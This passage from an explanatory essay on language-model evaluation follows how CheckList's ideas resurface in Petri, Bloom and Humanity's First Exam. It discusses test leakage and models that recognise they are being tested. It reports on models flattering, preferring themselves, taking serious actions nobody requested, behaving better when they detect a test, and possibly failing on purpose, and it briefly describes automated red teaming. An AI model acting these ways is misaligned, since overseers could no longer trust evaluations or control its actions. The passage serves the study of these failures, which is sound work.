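In another check, Gupta and colleagues created models with known behavior by giving two Claude models hidden instructions to act out ten quirks, such as flattery or growing steadily more cheerful. Bloom's scores clearly separated the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the transcripts showed the ordinary model did about as much. This is strong evidence that Bloom detects conspicuous behavior, but weaker evidence that it detects subtle behavior, because a model instructed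 to flatter people will probably do it openly.

The model that plays the user also affects the score. With most models in that role, the cheerfulness quirk raised the target's score by about 6 points, but with GPT-5 it raised the score by only 1. A low score can therefore mean that the model playing the user failed to bring out the behavior. Rankings were more stable than scores, but they still changed. When the researchers varied how much reasoning the testing model did, the rankings of four Claude models agreed only weakly, at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sonnet 4.5 was always the least biased toward itself, while the other three changed places.

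### Where the shared ideas come from

All of CheckList's elements appear in current evaluations, sometimes in a different form. The last column of the table gives the source each evaluation cites for the idea or, if it cites none, its relation to CheckList.

| Element of CheckList | Present evaluation | Source or relation |
|---|---|---|
| List of capabilities | *Humanity's First Exam* | Social-media posts about models' errors |
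| Easy cases that must not fail | *Humanity's First Exam* | The same posts |
| Invariance | *TAI3*, which rewrites an agent's task without changing what the user wants | Cites CheckList |
| Directional expectation | Bloom's comparison of models with and without a quirk | Quirks from Anthropic's work on auditing agents |
| Help from a model in writing tests | Petri | The report on Petri 2.0 doesn't mention CheckList |
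| Black-box comparison of vendors | *Humanity's First Exam*, Petri and Bloom | Common practice, which HELM had already applied to 30 models |

The directional example is the loosest match because Bloom's comparison checks that the test's score rises when it should, whereas CheckList's directional tests check the target model. The 2026 study of negation is a closer match, since negating a question should change a model's answer.

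The role of models in writing tests has changed the most. With CheckList and AdaTest, a person chose from a model's suggestions. With Petri and Bloom, models write the scenario, hold the conversation and grade it, while the researcher mainly writes the instructions and reads a sample of the transcripts.

Comparing vendors was the least original part of CheckList, since researchers were already comparing companies' models on shared datasets. CheckList gave them narrower tests. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes these tests as easy to add to existing benchmarks.

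Current evaluations draw on adversarial datasets, which are built by searching for inputs that models get wrong, as well as on CheckList and the software testing that inspired it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a distracting sentence to each passage without changing the right answer, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75 to 36 out of 100. This was effectively an invariance test, three years before CheckList. *Humanity's First Exam* continues the adversarial tradition with a public contest to find everyday questions that current models get wrong.

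Petri most closely resembles red teaming, a practice from military and security work in which people play the attacker. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues had one model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to detect offensive replies, finding tens of thousands. Like Petri, their system had a tester, a target and a judge, but it tested for far fewer kinds of harm.

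CheckList anticipated much of what evaluators now do by combining many of these ideas early and applying them to language models. The evidence that it led to current evaluations is much weaker, and is strongest for smaller projects such as *TAI3*.

### Long tasks and disputed answers

CheckList's test cases were short, but agents now work on tasks with hundreds of steps. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that publicly available models could complete some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

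It is hard to generate 200 independent versions of a task like that from a template, and running them would be expensive. A failure is also hard to trace, because the agent may have misread the request, made a mistake partway through or stopped too early. The 50% threshold measures how far a model's abilities extend, while CheckList's easy tests measure whether people can rely on them. A model could therefore do very well on METR's tasks and still fail an easy test such as counting coffee mugs.

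One run per case was enough for the classifiers in CheckList's experiments because they always returned the same label for the same input. Text generators can return different outputs for the same input, so testing them takes repeated runs. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) points out that a prompt may show no failures in the first few tries and still fail later. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass four tries in a row 81% of the time. A tester needs about 300 tries to be 95% sure of seeing a failure that happens 1% of the time.

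CheckList also assumed that people would agree on the expected output. HateCheck left out jokes because people disagree about them, but evaluators of assistants can't avoid every such case. Petri's newer scenarios include conflicts between professional duties and ethical concerns, and one of its scores measures "unprompted initiative", meaning surprising actions that nobody requested and that have serious effects. Some people would want a model to report a crime it discovers and others would consider that a dangerous habit, so the score can measure how often a model acts this way but can't establish how often it should.

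The testing model's own biases may also affect the questions it writes, so a measure of political bias could vary with the choice of testing model. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions, GPT-5's were mostly neutral, while Grok 4's leaned toward the Democrats more than any other model's. Giving the models web access made their questions more neutral.

Bloom lacks some of CheckList's precision. Gupta and colleagues warn that it is a poor choice when exactly one word must change between two cases, or when the answer is objectively right or wrong. To test for self-preference, the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 measures how much more often a model picks an option once that option carries the model's name. This isolates the effect of the name, as an invariance test would. Bloom instead measures how often a model picks its own option across many varied situations.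 The two methods ranked four Claude models in the same order, which makes the ranking more believable than either result alone would.

### Tests that leak into training

CheckList's public test suites may have leaked into training data. Parts of BIG-bench, another public collection of tests, got into GPT-4's training data, even though the files contained a marker so that developers could filter them out. OpenAI disclosed this in its technical report on GPT-4 (2023) and left BIG-bench out of its results.

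Keeping test questions secret helps prevent models from memorizing them. Rojas reports that 432 of the 544 prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* are private. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the questions for errors, such as the mislabeled test in CheckList's public suite, and have to trust Google, which has its own models in the ranking. Bloom instead generates new scenarios on each run, so there is no fixed list to memorize, but a model trained on old Bloom conversations could still learn what they look like.

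Language models improve over time even on tests whose questions are kept secret. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 questions meant to be easy for people. Its website used to claim that everyday human reasoning "still surpasses" leading models, but those words are now crossed out. Nine people averaged 83.7% on the test, and the last model listed as falling short of that average, a version of Claude Fable, scored 81.9%.

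Developers can also train on the tests deliberately, as Ribeiro and colleagues did in 2019. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents looked for ways to train away ten kinds of misbehavior. The company cautions that evaluations like Petri are "only proxies for real-world misalignment" and says it didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. Experience with CheckList's suites suggests that such gains should be checked on tests from another source.

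### Models that recognize a test

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would with real users. CheckList didn't have this problem, because BERT had no concept of being tested, and recognizing "The food is not poor" as a test sentence wouldn't have helped it classify the sentence. Recognition matters most when a test measures what a model chooses to do, although a model could also hide an ability by failing on purpose.

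Gupta and colleagues had the judge look for conversations in which a model spontaneously said it was probably being evaluated. Of the 16 models, only Grok 4 and three Claude models of the 4.5 generation did so repeatedly. When the researchers removed conversations that Sonnet 4.5 had recognized as tests or that seemed unrealistic or invalid, the rate of self-preference rose slightly. This fits the worry that models look better on tests they recognize, but unrealistic scenarios may also fail to bring out a behavior for other reasons.

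Anthropic tried to make Petri's scenarios more convincing in two ways. Staff rewrote the seed instructions to add background details and remove obvious bait, and a separate model checked each of the auditor's messages and sent back any that seemed implausible for rewriting. In Claude models, the new instructions reduced mentions of being tested by a median of 21.7%, the checks by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. The researchers could count only these mentions, and they had no firm evidence about models that recognized a test without mentioning it.

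Most models misbehaved about as often in the more realistic scenarios as before. This is mildly reassuring, though models that recognized the test without saying so could produce the same result. Several models took less unprompted initiative, probably because, judging by the transcripts, the opportunities to act were now less obvious and some models missed them. Making a test more realistic can therefore lower a model's score even if the model would behave the same way once it noticed the opportunity.

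The problem has continued with newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) reports more signs that the model could tell when it was being evaluated. Astra also has the top score on *Humanity's First Exam*, where recognition is much less of a concern because knowing that a question comes from an exam doesn't help the model answer it, for example when it has to count steaming mugs.
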